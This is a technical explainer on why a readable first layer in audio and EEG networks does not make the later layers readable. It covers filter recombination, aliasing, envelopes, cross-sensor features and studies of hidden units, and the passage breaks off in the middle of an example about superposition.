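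Whether a ReLU layer loses information depends on more than its number of outputs. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) gives an exact condition that also accounts for the thresholds and the range of the data. For every input, the filters that remain active must be varied enough to determine that input by themselves. SincNet avoids this difficulty by using a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. Puthawala and colleagues note that a leaky ReLU loses no information if the filters before it lose none.

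Squaring removes the sign of each filter's output, so a recording and its upside-down copy give identical results. With enough varied filters, the recording's overall sign is the only information lost. Pooling usually loses more. For example, taking the maximum of each three values gives 5 for both (1, 5, 2) and (3, 5, 0). LEAF's smoothing and downsampling also discard fast changes in a band's energy.

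When h loses information, the network can still compute every function F that gives the same answer for any two recordings that h maps to the same output. Pooling, for example, may prevent the later layers from using fine timing, but they can still combine bands.

### What the first layer does rule out

If every first-layer filter blocks frequencies above 4 kHz, adding a sound above 4 kHz doesn't change the feature maps, any later feature, or the final prediction. The same is true of changes to a sensor's recording if the first layer multiplies that recording by zero. This holds however complicated the later layers are, and it is the only conclusion about the whole network that follows from the first layer alone.

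In *Harmonic Convolutional Networks based on Discrete Cosine Transform*, Ulicny, Krylov and Dahyot (2020) built image-recognition networks whose filters are fixed cosine patterns, each with its own spatial frequency. The zero-frequency pattern measures average brightness, and without it in the first layer, a network cannot respond to a constant added to every pixel, however it is trained. They trained networks on photographs of toys under one kind of lighting and tested them under others. An ordinary network misclassified 26.3–31.2% of the test images, compared with 10.2–18.9% for the network without the brightness filter. The networks differed in other ways too, so the missing filter may not account for the whole improvement.

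A readable first layer can show that a frequency band has been removed, but the information people associate with that band can remain elsewhere in the signal. A voice with a pitch of 133 Hz also has energy at 266 Hz, 399 Hz and further multiples. A network whose first layer removes everything below 200 Hz can still compute the pitch from the spacing of these harmonics. Similarly, switching off one electrode doesn't remove a brain signal that neighbouring electrodes also pick up.

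Real filters also leak some signal from outside their band. Even with its Hamming window, a sinc filter typically weakens frequencies well outside its band by a factor of about 400, which a later weight of 400 would undo. SincNet also normalises the output of its sinc layer, rescaling it to a standard spread. If a clip contains only sound in a blocked band, this step can bring the faint remainder back to nearly normal strength. The faulty EEG layer that Jeon and colleagues examined also let a little of the 8–30 Hz range through. Before claiming that a network cannot use a band, researchers need to add a signal in that band and check that the output stays the same.

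### Two clean bands add up to a multi-band filter

Later layers don't even have to undo the first layer to get around its constraint. A weighted sum of filter outputs is already the output of a new filter. Suppose a unit in the second layer gives the feature maps y₁, …, y_K the weights a₁, …, a_K. Writing out each map and reordering the sums gives

Σ_j a_j · y_j[n] = Σ_j a_j · Σ_l w_j[l] · x[n−l] = Σ_l (Σ_j a_j · w_j[l]) · x[n−l]

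The expression in brackets is a list of weights that slides along the recording, so it is itself a filter. Its frequency response is the same weighted sum of the original filters' responses, Σ_j a_j·W_j(f). *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation* (2025) proves a general version of this for layers with any stride and padding.

If a second-layer unit adds the outputs of two sinc filters, one passing 100–200 Hz and the other 900–1,400 Hz, with weights of 1 and 1, its output is that of a single filter that passes both bands and blocks the range between them. Ravanelli and Bengio designed their constraint to prevent such multi-band filters, but it prevents them only in the first layer.

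A different first layer can produce the same hidden feature. Suppose the two filters pass 100–1,400 Hz and 200–900 Hz, and the unit subtracts the second from the first. The combined filter again passes 100–200 Hz and 900–1,400 Hz, and it has exactly the same weights as the previous one. Someone reading this first layer would find a filter labelled 200–900 Hz and might conclude that the feature depends on that band, when the feature ignores it.

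Sinc filters are symmetric in time, so any weighted sum of them at a single time point is symmetric too, which means they can't produce every possible filter. But nine of the 3×3 cosine patterns used by Ulicny and colleagues can be combined into any 3×3 filter. The researchers took a trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and rewrote each of its learned filters as a weighted sum of these fixed patterns. Each of the new filters had a readable frequency, and the network performed exactly as before.

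If there is no nonlinearity or pooling between the first two layers, each second-layer unit is exactly equivalent to a new set of filters applied directly to the input. This is the case in ShallowNet, an EEG decoder described in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization* (2017). Its first layer filters each electrode's recording over time, and its second layer forms weighted sums over filters and electrodes. The network squares the values only after the second layer. The paper notes that two such layers could in principle be combined into one. If w_j is filter j and b_{j,e} is the weight a second-layer unit gives to that filter's output at electrode e, the unit effectively applies the filter Σ_j b_{j,e}·w_j to electrode e. So the same unit can pick out different frequencies at different electrodes, even though all electrodes share one readable set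 of first-layer filters.

In SincNet, pooling, normalisation and a leaky ReLU come between the layers, so the result holds only approximately. An ordinary ReLU shows what changes. Since ReLU(y) = ½y + ½|y|, a weighted sum of ReLU outputs is

Σ_j a_j · ReLU(y_j) = ½ · Σ_j a_j · y_j + ½ · Σ_j a_j · |y_j|

The first half is the output of the multi-band filter at half strength. The second half mixes the magnitudes of the bands, which no single filter could do. The nonlinearity therefore gives later layers more ways to combine bands and does not keep the bands separate.

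### Networks that learn only how to recombine

If later layers can build the filters they need by combining existing ones, training the existing filters should matter little. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, tested this on image networks by freezing all filters larger than a single pixel at their random starting values and training everything else. Only some of the networks have pointwise convolutions directly after these filters to recombine them. A pointwise convolution computes weighted sums of the feature maps at each pixel separately.

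On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, freezing the filters lowered accuracy by only 1.6–1.9 percentage points in networks with pointwise convolutions, but by at least 16 points in networks without them. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, accuracy fell by 3.2–8.2 points with recombination and 35.3 points without it. These networks apply normalisation and nonlinearities between the filters and the pointwise convolutions, so recombination evidently works well even when the algebra is only approximate.

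The networks in this comparison also differ in depth and width, so Gavrikov and Keuper ran an experiment with a single architecture. They put a pointwise convolution directly after every filter layer, then increased the number of filters available for recombination. Each block can be folded into one ordinary convolution, so the extra filters do not expand what it can compute. The table gives the ImageNet results, each from a single training run.

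| Network (ResNet-18d) | Accuracy with frozen random filters (%) | Accuracy with learned filters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no added recombination | 37.85 | 72.60 |
| Recombination, same number of filters | 61.28 | 71.82 |
| Recombination, 8 times as many filters | 71.30 | 71.88 |
| Recombination, 64 times as many filters | 72.46 | 71.94 |

With enough filters to recombine, a network with random filters came within 0.14 points of the original trained network. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network with 128 times as many frozen filters reached 91.89% accuracy, compared with 91.60% for the original with learned filters. This difference is small compared with the variation between runs, and the networks performed about equally well on two other datasets. The results therefore support the conclusion that frozen filters can match learned ones, but not that they are better. Larger frozen filters need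 more recombination to match learned ones.

In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) found that networks with frozen random filters and trained mixing weights come close to the accuracy of fully trained networks, while those with trained filters and frozen mixing weights fall far behind. The choice of frozen filters still mattered. Accuracy dropped sharply when they applied the same few random filters to every feature map, and it collapsed when every filter just copied its input. They attribute the success of varied random filters partly to the range of frequencies these filters cover together.

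The collapse shows why it matters what the later layers can compute. The only trained mixing in these networks works on one pixel at a time, so when the filters copy their input, no later layer can compare neighbouring pixels, even though the copies lose no information. SincNet's later layers are much less restricted, because its second and third layers have their own trained filters over time.

Random filters are not readable, so these experiments can't by themselves show what happens behind readable ones. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) come closer to showing this in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"*. They worked with ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, an image network with 18 blocks. Each block contains one depthwise layer, in which each filter processes only one feature map, and no other layer in the block compares neighbouring pixels. They replaced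 the learned filters in these layers with just eight fixed ones, such as a blur, a sharpening filter and several edge detectors, and accuracy on ImageNet was almost as good. A person can name every one of these filters at every depth, but knowing the names doesn't explain how the network distinguishes 1,000 classes, because that information is in the weights that recombine the maps.

The closest evidence for sound comes from *Acoustic Model Adaptation from Raw Waveforms with SincNet* (Fainberg, Klejch and colleagues, 2019). They trained a speech recogniser with 40 sinc filters from three starting layouts: the mel scale, evenly spread bands, and 40 identical narrow bands at the bottom of the range. The identical filters moved towards a mel-like layout, and the evenly spread ones stayed mostly even. The final filters differed markedly, but the networks got 30.6%, 30.3% and 30.2% of words wrong.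 Fainberg and colleagues suggest that the later layers learned to use the different filters in different ways, much as later layers did in Chowers and Weiss's networks with frozen first layers.

Another of their experiments shows that the cutoffs matter once the later layers are fixed. The recogniser, trained on adult speech, had a 68.2% word error rate on children's speech. Retraining only the 80 cutoffs, with all later layers frozen, reduced this to 31.7%. Moving the filters can therefore greatly change how well a fixed g performs, but a g trained along with them can adjust to very different filters.

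### Does the constraint at least steer training?

Training doesn't pick g at random from all the functions that would fit. Constraining the first layer could make some solutions easier to find than others, and perhaps the easier ones have simpler hidden features.

The form of a network affects the result of training even when it doesn't affect what the network can compute. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018) compares convolutional and fully connected networks without nonlinearities, which can represent exactly the same functions. Ordinary gradient training leads the convolutional networks towards solutions that use few frequencies. Gavrikov and Keuper observed a similar effect in nonlinear networks. Adding trainable recombination to networks with learned filters didn't change which functions they could compute, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100,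 a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, from 60.8% to 59.4% and made the filters less varied. SincNet's constraint also helps training. On LibriSpeech, SincNet needed 1,200 passes through the data, compared with 1,800 for the ordinary network.

None of these results concerns the readability of hidden features. A network can train faster and reach higher accuracy while its later layers mix bands in any way. The preference for few frequencies comes closest, since a feature that uses few frequencies is easier to describe. But the proof covers only linear networks with a single output, and the effect comes from ordinary convolutions, with no constraint to make them readable. To show that a constrained input layer leads to simpler hidden features, researchers would have to train pairs of networks that differ only in the first layer and compare what their later layers respond to.

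Such a comparison might even favour the ordinary network. When a task needs two separate bands at once, an ordinary first layer can learn one filter that passes both, and a plot of that filter's frequency response shows the combination. Each filter in a sinc layer passes only one band, so a later layer has to combine them, and the combination is harder to find there.

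## How do later layers mix frequency bands and sensors?

A weighted sum of two bands contains only frequencies that were already in the recording. The nonlinearity that follows creates new ones, and pooling can then shift them to other frequencies. So a frequency in a hidden layer may not match any frequency in the recording.

### Squaring a sum of two bands

Suppose an EEG recording has 250 samples per second and the first layer has two clean filters, one for 7–13 Hz and one for 20–26 Hz. The first feature map contains a 10 Hz wave and the second a 23 Hz wave, both with an amplitude of 1. A unit in the second layer adds the two maps and squares the sum, which is the order of steps in ShallowNet. With a = 2π·10t and b = 2π·23t, where t is the time in seconds, the unit computes

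(cos a + cos b)² = cos² a + cos² b + 2·cos a·cos b

Two standard identities turn these products into sums of waves:

cos² a = ½ + ½·cos 2a
2·cos a·cos b = cos(b − a) + cos(b + a)

The output is therefore

1 + ½·cos 2a + ½·cos 2b + cos(b − a) + cos(b + a)

This is a constant of 1, plus waves at 20 and 46 Hz with amplitude ½ and waves at 13 and 33 Hz with amplitude 1. The original 10 and 23 Hz waves are gone. The 20 and 46 Hz waves are harmonics at double the original frequencies, and the 13 and 33 Hz waves are at their difference and sum.

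The 13 and 33 Hz waves come from the product of the two bands, so they disappear if either original wave is missing. They also appear only because the network adds the maps before squaring. If it squared each map first, only the constant and the harmonics would remain. A 13 Hz wave in the output is not enough to identify the two waves that produced it, because 8 and 21 Hz would give the same difference, as would 12 and 25 Hz.

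### Fewer samples, different frequencies

Suppose the next step keeps only 50 samples per second. Samples at that rate can represent frequencies only up to 25 Hz, so aliasing makes any faster wave look like a slower one. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Synthesizing InSAR Patches* (Sibler, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the slower wave's frequency as the original frequency minus the nearest multiple of the sampling rate. For the 33 Hz wave, this is 33 − 50 = −17. The minus sign affects only the phase, so the wave appears at 17 Hz. The 46 Hz wave appears at 4 Hz.

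If the network simply keeps every fifth sample, the amplitudes stay the same. Mean pooling over groups of five samples multiplies the amplitude of a wave with frequency f by

|sin(5πf/250) / (5·sin(πf/250))|

| Origin | Frequency after squaring (Hz) | Amplitude | Frequency at 50 samples per second (Hz) | Amplitude after mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, 23 − 10 | 13 | 1 | 13 | 0.90 |
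| Twice 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.38 |
| Sum, 23 + 10 | 33 | 1 | 17 | 0.43 |
| Twice 23 | 46 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.05 |

Mean pooling nearly removes the wave that ends up at 4 Hz, but a later weight of 11 would restore it. The wave at 17 Hz keeps more than 40% of its amplitude.

Suppose a filter in the third layer responds only to 4 Hz in this map. The first layer blocks 4 Hz, so the filter cannot respond to a 4 Hz wave in the recording. It responds to a 23 Hz wave, and also to waves of 8 and 12 Hz that occur together, because their difference is 4 Hz. Someone who plots the filter's frequency response might mistake it for a detector of slow brain waves.

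A network could avoid aliasing by removing high frequencies before it drops samples. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, explain why image networks often can't learn to do this. A filter that cuts off sharply has to be much longer than the filters in most layers. Some downsampling steps use filters with a single weight, which weaken all frequencies equally.

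Aliasing makes a single feature map ambiguous, but a layer's maps together may still distinguish the original frequencies. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) trained an image network to sort wave patterns into 400 classes by frequency. It was 99.2% accurate, even though more than half of the frequency components in its downsampled maps were aliased. When noise made the task harder, adding feature maps to each layer helped, but adding layers did not. Ribeiro and Schön suggest that later layers recover the frequencies by comparing maps. If so, a person who inspects only one map could misidentify a frequency that the network classifies correctly.

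*Structural Bottlenecks on Frequency Representation in End-to-End Audio Models* (Cosme-Clifford, 2026) examines the encoders of EnCodec, DAC and Stable Audio, three models that compress or generate sound. These encoders reduce a recording to about 22 to 150 time points per second. At 150 points per second, tones of 440 and 590 Hz both end up at 10 Hz, and all the harmonics of a 100 Hz note end up at 0 or 50 Hz. In tests with 643 synthetic mixtures of tones, 31–35% of the tones shared a peak with another tone in the encoder's output. The sampling rates alone predicted these collisions with a correlation of about 0.99.

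Cosme-Clifford concludes that such tones become indistinguishable and that nothing later can separate them, but looked for peaks in each output channel separately. Two tones can share a peak in every channel and still differ in how strong that peak is from channel to channel. Ribeiro and Schön think their network used this kind of difference.

### What ReLU adds

ReLU creates new frequencies too, but it also keeps the original ones. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis*, give the Fourier series for a single sine wave:

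ReLU(sin ωt) = 1/π + ½·sin ωt − (2/π)·[(cos 2ωt)/3 + (cos 4ωt)/15 + (cos 6ωt)/35 + …]

For a 10 Hz wave with an amplitude of 1, ReLU outputs a constant of 0.318, a 10 Hz wave with an amplitude of 0.5, and new waves with amplitudes of 0.212 at 20 Hz, 0.042 at 40 Hz and 0.018 at 60 Hz. These harmonics continue indefinitely, so some are always too high in frequency for the samples to represent. Watanabe and Wolf (2020), in *Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU*, note that ReLU therefore adds lower frequencies when the original wave is faster than a quarter of the sampling rate. For example, at 100 samples per second, the first new harmonic of a 40 Hz wave is at 80 Hz, but it appears at 20 Hz.

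*DC is all you need* (Kechris, Dan and colleagues, 2024) handles several waves at once by writing ReLU(x) as ½x + ½√(x²) and expanding the square root as a series. The square inside the root produces the same sums and differences as before, and the higher terms combine these again. The original 10 and 23 Hz waves remain at an amplitude of 0.5, while their difference and sum, 13 and 33 Hz, have amplitudes of about 0.27, and the doubled frequencies about 0.09. ReLU therefore mixes the two bands less thoroughly than squaring does.

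Pooling may remove the new high frequencies. Kechris and colleagues examined a network that estimates heart rate from a smartwatch's optical sensor. Its first three convolutional layers produced waves at multiples of the heart rate, and the mean pooling that followed removed the higher ones. The constant component remained prominent throughout.

That constant can carry information about frequency. If a filter outputs a wave with amplitude c, the average after ReLU is c/π, and c depends on the wave's frequency. Kechris and colleagues showed this with a single filter of two random, untrained weights, followed by ReLU and an average over time. Waves near 3, 5 and 10 Hz gave three different averages. The feature therefore distinguishes frequencies in the recording, although it is a single number and has no frequency of its own.

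### Envelopes

The strength of a band usually rises and falls over time, and the curve that follows it is the band's envelope. A network can compute it much as LEAF does, by squaring or rectifying the feature map and smoothing the result. Take a 10 Hz wave whose amplitude varies twice a second:

x = (1 + ½·cos(2π·2t))·cos(2π·10t)

Squaring produces waves around 20 Hz and a slower part. If the smoothing removes everything around 20 Hz, what remains is

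0.5625 + 0.5·cos(2π·2t) + 0.0625·cos(2π·4t)

A 23 Hz wave whose strength varies in the same way gives exactly the same result. A later filter tuned to 2 Hz therefore measures how quickly a band's strength varies, but the frequency of the band itself is no longer in the signal. That frequency can be identified only from which filter produced the map, and this information is lost once a later unit adds several maps together.

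Maximum pooling can have a similar effect. If each group of samples covers a full cycle of the wave, the maximum is close to the height of the wave's peaks. *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (2022) shows that, for image filters under certain conditions, the maximum is comparable to a standard mathematical measure of the envelope. But at 16,000 samples per second, a 500 Hz wave takes 32 samples per cycle, so the maximum of three samples still follows the wave rather than its envelope.

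Two steady tones in one band also produce a varying envelope, because they alternately reinforce and cancel each other. *One or Two Frequencies?* (Lostanlen, Cohen-Hadria and Bello, 2020) studies this effect in the scattering transform, a network of fixed filters that repeatedly splits a signal into bands and measures their strength. The second layer responds to the difference in frequency between two tones only when the tones have similar amplitudes, one first-layer filter passes both, and a second-layer filter passes their difference.

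A network can compute a voice's pitch this way when its first layer has removed the pitch frequency. For a pitch of 133 Hz, the seventh and eighth harmonics are at 931 and 1,064 Hz. A first-layer filter for 900–1,400 Hz passes both, and the envelope of its output varies at 133 Hz.

*Deep Scattering Spectrum* (2013) gives an example with two notes 75 Hz apart. The second layer responds strongly at 75 Hz when the notes sound together as a chord, but this response vanishes when the same notes sound one after the other.

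Networks also learn to measure envelopes without any built-in bands. Koumura, Terashima and Furukawa (2019), in *Cascaded Tuning to Amplitude Modulation for Natural Sound Recognition*, trained a 13-layer network on recordings of animals and environmental sounds. They tested it with white noise whose loudness varied at different rates. White noise contains all frequencies equally, so differences between bands do not reveal the rate. No unit in the first two layers was tuned to the rate. From the third layer on, some units followed the variations best at particular rates, and in higher layers the average activity of many units also changed with the rate. The network showed no such tuning before training.

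### Relations between sensors

The same algebra applies when a unit adds recordings from different sensors. Suppose two electrodes record the same wave, but the second lags behind by a phase φ:

x₁ = cos θ
x₂ = cos(θ − φ)

Each recording has a mean power of ½, whatever the lag, because the average of a squared cosine is ½. The power of the sum is

mean of (x₁ + x₂)² = ½ + ½ + mean of 2·cos θ·cos(θ − φ) = 1 + cos φ

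For a 10 Hz wave, this is 2 with no lag, 1 with a lag of 25 milliseconds and 0 with a lag of 50 milliseconds. The feature measures a relation between the sensors, so filtering and measuring each sensor separately would show no difference between the three cases.

The feature does not measure only the lag, however. If the waves have amplitudes A₁ and A₂, its value is

½·A₁² + ½·A₂² + A₁·A₂·cos φ

Two waves in step, each with an amplitude of 1, give a value of 2, and so does a single wave with an amplitude of 2 when the other sensor records nothing. The same problem arises in models of depth perception, which combine the images from two eyes in the same way. *Vertical Binocular Disparity is Encoded Implicitly within a Model Neuronal Population* notes that a unit may respond strongly because the two images match or because each eye's image contains a strong feature.

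One remedy is to add a second unit that subtracts the recordings before squaring. *Luminance, Colour, Viewpoint and Border Enhanced Disparity Energy Model* notes that taking the difference between two such units cancels the terms that belong to only one eye. Here the difference is 2·A₁·A₂·cos φ, so dividing by 2·A₁·A₂ gives cos φ. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* gives a formula of this kind for the phase difference between the eyes. A network can build these steps, but a readable first layer does not guarantee that it will.

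Engineers have long combined sensors on purpose. *Attention-based Neural Beamforming Layers for Multi-channel Speech Recognition* (2021) defines beamforming as combining several sensors to emphasise a desired source and weaken interference from other directions. *ChannelAugment* (2021) describes a speech recogniser with a hidden layer designed to do this. For each frequency, the layer adds the microphone signals using trained weights and squares the magnitude of the sum.

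*End-to-end Binaural Sound Localisation from the Raw Waveform* (Vecchiotti, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presents a network that locates sounds by comparing the signals at two ears. Its first layer splits each ear's recording into the same 32 fixed bands, from 70 to 7,000 Hz. In each band, the next layer applies filters that cover both ears and 18 time points, or about 2.3 milliseconds. Sound takes only about half a millisecond to travel the 18 cm between the ears, so these filters can compare the two signals at every possible delay. After training on recordings from several rooms, the network located speech in an unfamiliar room with a typical error of 1.5° to 3.5°.

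Vecchiotti and colleagues describe the resulting features as closely related to the time and level differences between the ears, the cues that human listeners use. The design makes this plausible, and it would let us describe the hidden features in familiar terms. But they analyzed trained filters only in the first layer of a second network, which learned its own frequency filters. They did not test which relation any of the two-ear filters measures.

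### One band strong while another is weak

Let A and B be the envelopes of two frequency bands. A later unit can compute ReLU(A + B − 1.5) to respond only when both are strong. Its output is 0.5 if both are 1, and 0 if one is 1 and the other is 0. Another unit can compute ReLU(A − B − 0.5) to respond when A is strong and B is weak. Its output is 0.5 if A is 1 and B is 0, and 0 if both are 1.

If someone tests the second unit only on recordings without band B, it looks like a simple detector for band A. Its dependence on B appears only when B is present, and removing B then makes the unit more active. The first unit also outputs 0.5 when A is 2 and B is 0, so one loud band can activate it even though it seems to require both. Normalising the loudness reduces this problem, but then the response to A depends on everything else in the recording.

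*"What Not" Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth* (Goncalves and Welchman, 2017) describes a related kind of feature in a small network trained to distinguish near from far. The network had 28 learned filters, each covering the images from both eyes, and was 99.23% accurate on new images. Most of the filters responded best to different features in the two eyes, such as a bright edge in one and a dark edge in the other, a mismatch that a single object would not normally produce. The output layer used these mismatches as evidence against a particular depth.

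When Goncalves and Welchman removed the seven filters that responded to the most similar features in both eyes, accuracy on random-dot images did not fall. Removing seven filters at random usually lowered it considerably. Strong activity in one of these filters is evidence against a depth rather than for it, so knowing which images activate the filter is not enough to explain it.

### How fast the combinations multiply

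Yüce, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2021), in *A Structured Dictionary Perspective on Implicit Neural Representations*, prove a limit on the frequencies that later layers can create. They study networks that store a signal, taking a position or time as input and returning the signal's value there. The first layer of these networks turns the input into waves with known frequencies f₁, …, f_T. If every later nonlinearity is a polynomial of degree K, then after D nonlinear layers each frequency has the form

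s₁·f₁ + s₂·f₂ + … + s_T·f_T

where the s values are positive or negative whole numbers, or zero, and their absolute values add up to at most K^D. Filters over time change only the amplitude and phase of a wave, so the same limit applies when a convolutional network receives T pure waves, as long as it does not drop samples.

If each layer applies a polynomial of degree 2, such as squaring, two waves can produce at most 7 frequencies after one layer, 21 after two and 73 after three, counting the constant and the original frequencies. If each of 80 bands contains one wave, the limit is 6,481 after one layer and about 14 million after two. A 200-millisecond clip with 16,000 samples per second has only about 1,600 distinguishable frequencies, so on average nearly 9,000 possible combinations would share each one. Nobody could therefore tell which bands produced a frequency in a hidden layer without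 examining the weights.

The number of possible conjunctions grows even faster. With 80 bands, there are 12,640 ways to pick two and require each to be strong or weak, and 657,280 ways to do this with three. If a rule can require each band to be strong, require it to be weak or leave it unrestricted, there are 3⁸⁰ possible rules, or about 10³⁸.

These numbers count possible combinations, and a trained network uses only a tiny fraction of them. High-order combinations usually have small amplitudes, as the series for ReLU shows. In *Content-Aware Frequency Encoding for Implicit Neural Representations with Fourier-Chebyshev Features*, Ke, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that adding layers to a network that stores images hardly improved its accuracy, although the extra layers should in theory give it many more frequencies. They conclude that deep networks are inefficient at composing the frequencies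 they need. The large numbers matter mainly because they rule out checking every possible description of a hidden unit.

### Which mixed features have names

Many of these features are familiar to specialists. A hearing researcher would describe a response to the rate of an envelope as tuning to amplitude modulation. A musician would recognise the 75 Hz response as the interval between two notes. An acoustician could call a unit whose response depends on the lag between microphones a beamformer, and a phonetician might identify two strong formant bands as a vowel. None of these features corresponds to a single first-layer filter or sensor, but each has a short, testable description.

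Other features are hard to summarise. The signals that activate the filter tuned to 4 Hz have nothing in common except that squaring and downsampling turn them into 4 Hz waves. If a later unit adds this response to a phase relation between two electrodes and subtracts the envelope of a third band, a complete description in terms of bands and sensors may be almost as long as the list of its weights. The unit might still have a simple meaning in other terms, for example if these conditions occur together only during one kind of movement.

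Mixed features can preserve simple properties. Lostanlen and colleagues generated 2,500 artificial tones that varied in pitch, in how quickly the higher harmonics faded, and in the balance between odd and even harmonics. They described each tone with 37 values from the first two layers of the scattering transform, then arranged the tones in three dimensions by similarity. Each direction of the arrangement matched one of the three properties.

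With 6,177 values from Open-L3, a trained network, pitch became entangled with the fading of the harmonics. The researchers judged these arrangements by eye, and the tones were much simpler than natural sounds. Open-L3's features classify environmental sounds more accurately than those of the scattering transform.

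## What have hidden units been found to respond to?

Mixing inputs can produce far more features than any trained network could use, and researchers can learn which ones occur only by inspecting trained networks. They have done little of this with networks for sound and brain signals. Much of what they know about hidden units comes from networks for images and text.

### From phase to amplitude in an EEG network

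Hartmann, Schirrmeister and Ball (2017), in *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks*, traced frequencies through the layers of networks that decode movements from EEG. Fourteen people each completed about 1,000 four-second trials with 128 electrodes on the scalp. In each trial they moved the left hand, the right hand or both feet, or rested. A separate network for each person correctly classified an average of 88.6% of the test trials.

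The network's first layer was an ordinary convolution with unconstrained filters, so the study does not test a constrained input layer. The network's input was still readable, because each channel came from a known electrode and the researchers could alter any frequency in it. The network had five convolutions, with no nonlinearity between the first two, as in ShallowNet. Hartmann and colleagues therefore skipped the first and numbered the other four as layers 1 to 4.

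To test whether filters respond to amplitude, they split each trial into its frequencies with a Fourier transform. They multiplied the amplitude of each frequency at each electrode by a separate random factor close to 1, then converted the result back into a recording. If a filter measures the amplitude of 10 Hz waves, its average activity should change in a consistent direction whenever the factor for 10 Hz goes up. The correlation between the factors and the changes in activity shows how sensitive a filter is to each frequency's amplitude.

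To test whether filters respond to phase, they shifted each frequency in time without changing its strength. A filter that follows the individual peaks and troughs of a wave then becomes active at different moments, while a filter that measures only strength behaves almost as before. The shift was the same at all electrodes, so the lags between electrodes did not change.

Filters in layer 1 responded mainly to phase, and sensitivity to amplitude became noticeable only in layer 2. Sensitivity to phase had vanished and sensitivity to amplitude had levelled off by layer 2 for high gamma (50–100 Hz), layer 3 for beta (13–30 Hz) and layer 4 for alpha (7–13 Hz). In four of the 14 people, alpha reached this point in layer 3, together with beta.

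The later layers seem to measure the envelopes of bands, using earlier filters that follow the waves themselves. The order from fast to slow probably arises because each layer ends with maximum pooling, so deeper units cover longer stretches of the recording and can measure the envelopes of slower waves. At 250 samples per second, a full cycle takes about 3 samples at 75 Hz but 25 at 10 Hz. With different pooling sizes, the changes might not match the traditional EEG bands at all. Hartmann and colleagues suggest studying other architectures for this reason.

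The researchers altered the recording rather than a hidden layer, so aliasing could not mislead them about which frequencies mattered. But they looked for a separate effect of each frequency and averaged over all the filters in a layer. Their method therefore could not distinguish a unit that responds only when alpha and beta are both strong from one that adds the two, since both would look sensitive to each band. It also would not single out a unit that measures the lag between two electrodes.

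The researchers also collected the stretches of recording that activated each filter most, and fitted both a sine wave and a straight line to each stretch. The sine wave always fitted better, but that was nearly guaranteed, because part of a very slow sine wave looks like a straight line. In the last layer, the sine wave fitted only slightly better than the line.

This poor fit does not prove that the last layer detects complicated patterns, because its units cover longer stretches, and a steady sine wave poorly describes a rhythm that strengthens and fades, even for a filter that measures only the rhythm's strength. The median shapes of the preferred stretches are more informative. For some filters in the last layer, the median was nearly flat at first and then oscillated more and more strongly. Some medians looked more like the brain's mu rhythm than like a pure sine wave. An oscillation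 appears in a median only if the stretches are roughly in step, so these filters probably still followed phase to some extent, although the layer's average suggested otherwise. Hartmann and colleagues judged the shapes by eye, from one randomly chosen filter per person and layer, and describe this evidence as preliminary.

### Why later weights are harder to read

Researchers have studied hidden units in image networks for longer. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) explains why papers often show pictures of first-layer weights but rarely of later ones. First-layer weights apply to the red, green and blue values of pixels, so anyone can display them as a small image. A weight in a later layer applies to the output of a hidden unit, so knowing its value is of little use until someone has found out what that unit responds to.

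With a sinc layer, this problem starts one layer later. Each second-layer weight applies to a known frequency band, so a reader can at least list the bands that a second-layer unit combines. Third-layer weights apply to those combinations, and each combination needs its own interpretation.

Voss and colleagues compare understanding a neural network to working out what a compiled computer program does, where an analyst must name the stored values one by one. To name a unit, they often generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible. Once the units are named, the weights can become readable. For example, one unit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responds to cars, and its weights show that it is activated by windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part.

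Multiplying the weights of successive layers together, as if there were no nonlinearities between them, connects a later unit directly to an early layer. This shortcut sometimes shows what the later unit responds to. For one unit, it showed a response to an absence of colour in the centre of the unit's receptive field.

For other units the shortcut gives the wrong answer. InceptionV1 has units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse variation on the other, which often occurs where a sharp object meets a blurred background. A later unit detects boundaries by combining such units for both directions. In simplified form, if H is the strength of fine detail on the left and L is its strength on the right, the later unit computes

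ReLU(H − L) + ReLU(L − H) = |H − L|

Its output is 1 when one of H and L is 1 and the other is 0. Without the ReLUs, the sum would be (H − L) + (L − H) = 0. Multiplying the weights would therefore make the unit appear to ignore fine detail, although it depends on fine detail on both sides. The same cancellation could occur after a sinc layer, with H and L as the envelopes of two bands.

These units also show that a mixture of frequencies can have a simple meaning that nobody predicted. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write in *Zoom In* that the units that respond to fine detail on one side puzzled them at first. To find out what a unit detects, they combined seven kinds of evidence. For units that detect curves, for example, they drew artificial curves at many angles, checked which later units used the output, and set weights by hand to build a curve detector that behaved much like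 the original. All of this evidence came from the units themselves and their connections to other layers.

### Units with several meanings

The method is harder to apply when a unit has no single meaning. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic and found no shared property that would explain this combination, since the images that activate the unit most strongly contain whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts. Polysemantic units also make weights ambiguous. If two units have five meanings each, the weight between them could represent any of 25 connections between their meanings.

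In one layer of a network, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detected cars, but in the next layer the network seemed to spread this information over several units that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has units.

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a layer has two units, u₁ and u₂, and must represent laughter, speech and music. It can assign each sound a direction, which is a pattern of activity across both units:

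laughter: (1, 0)
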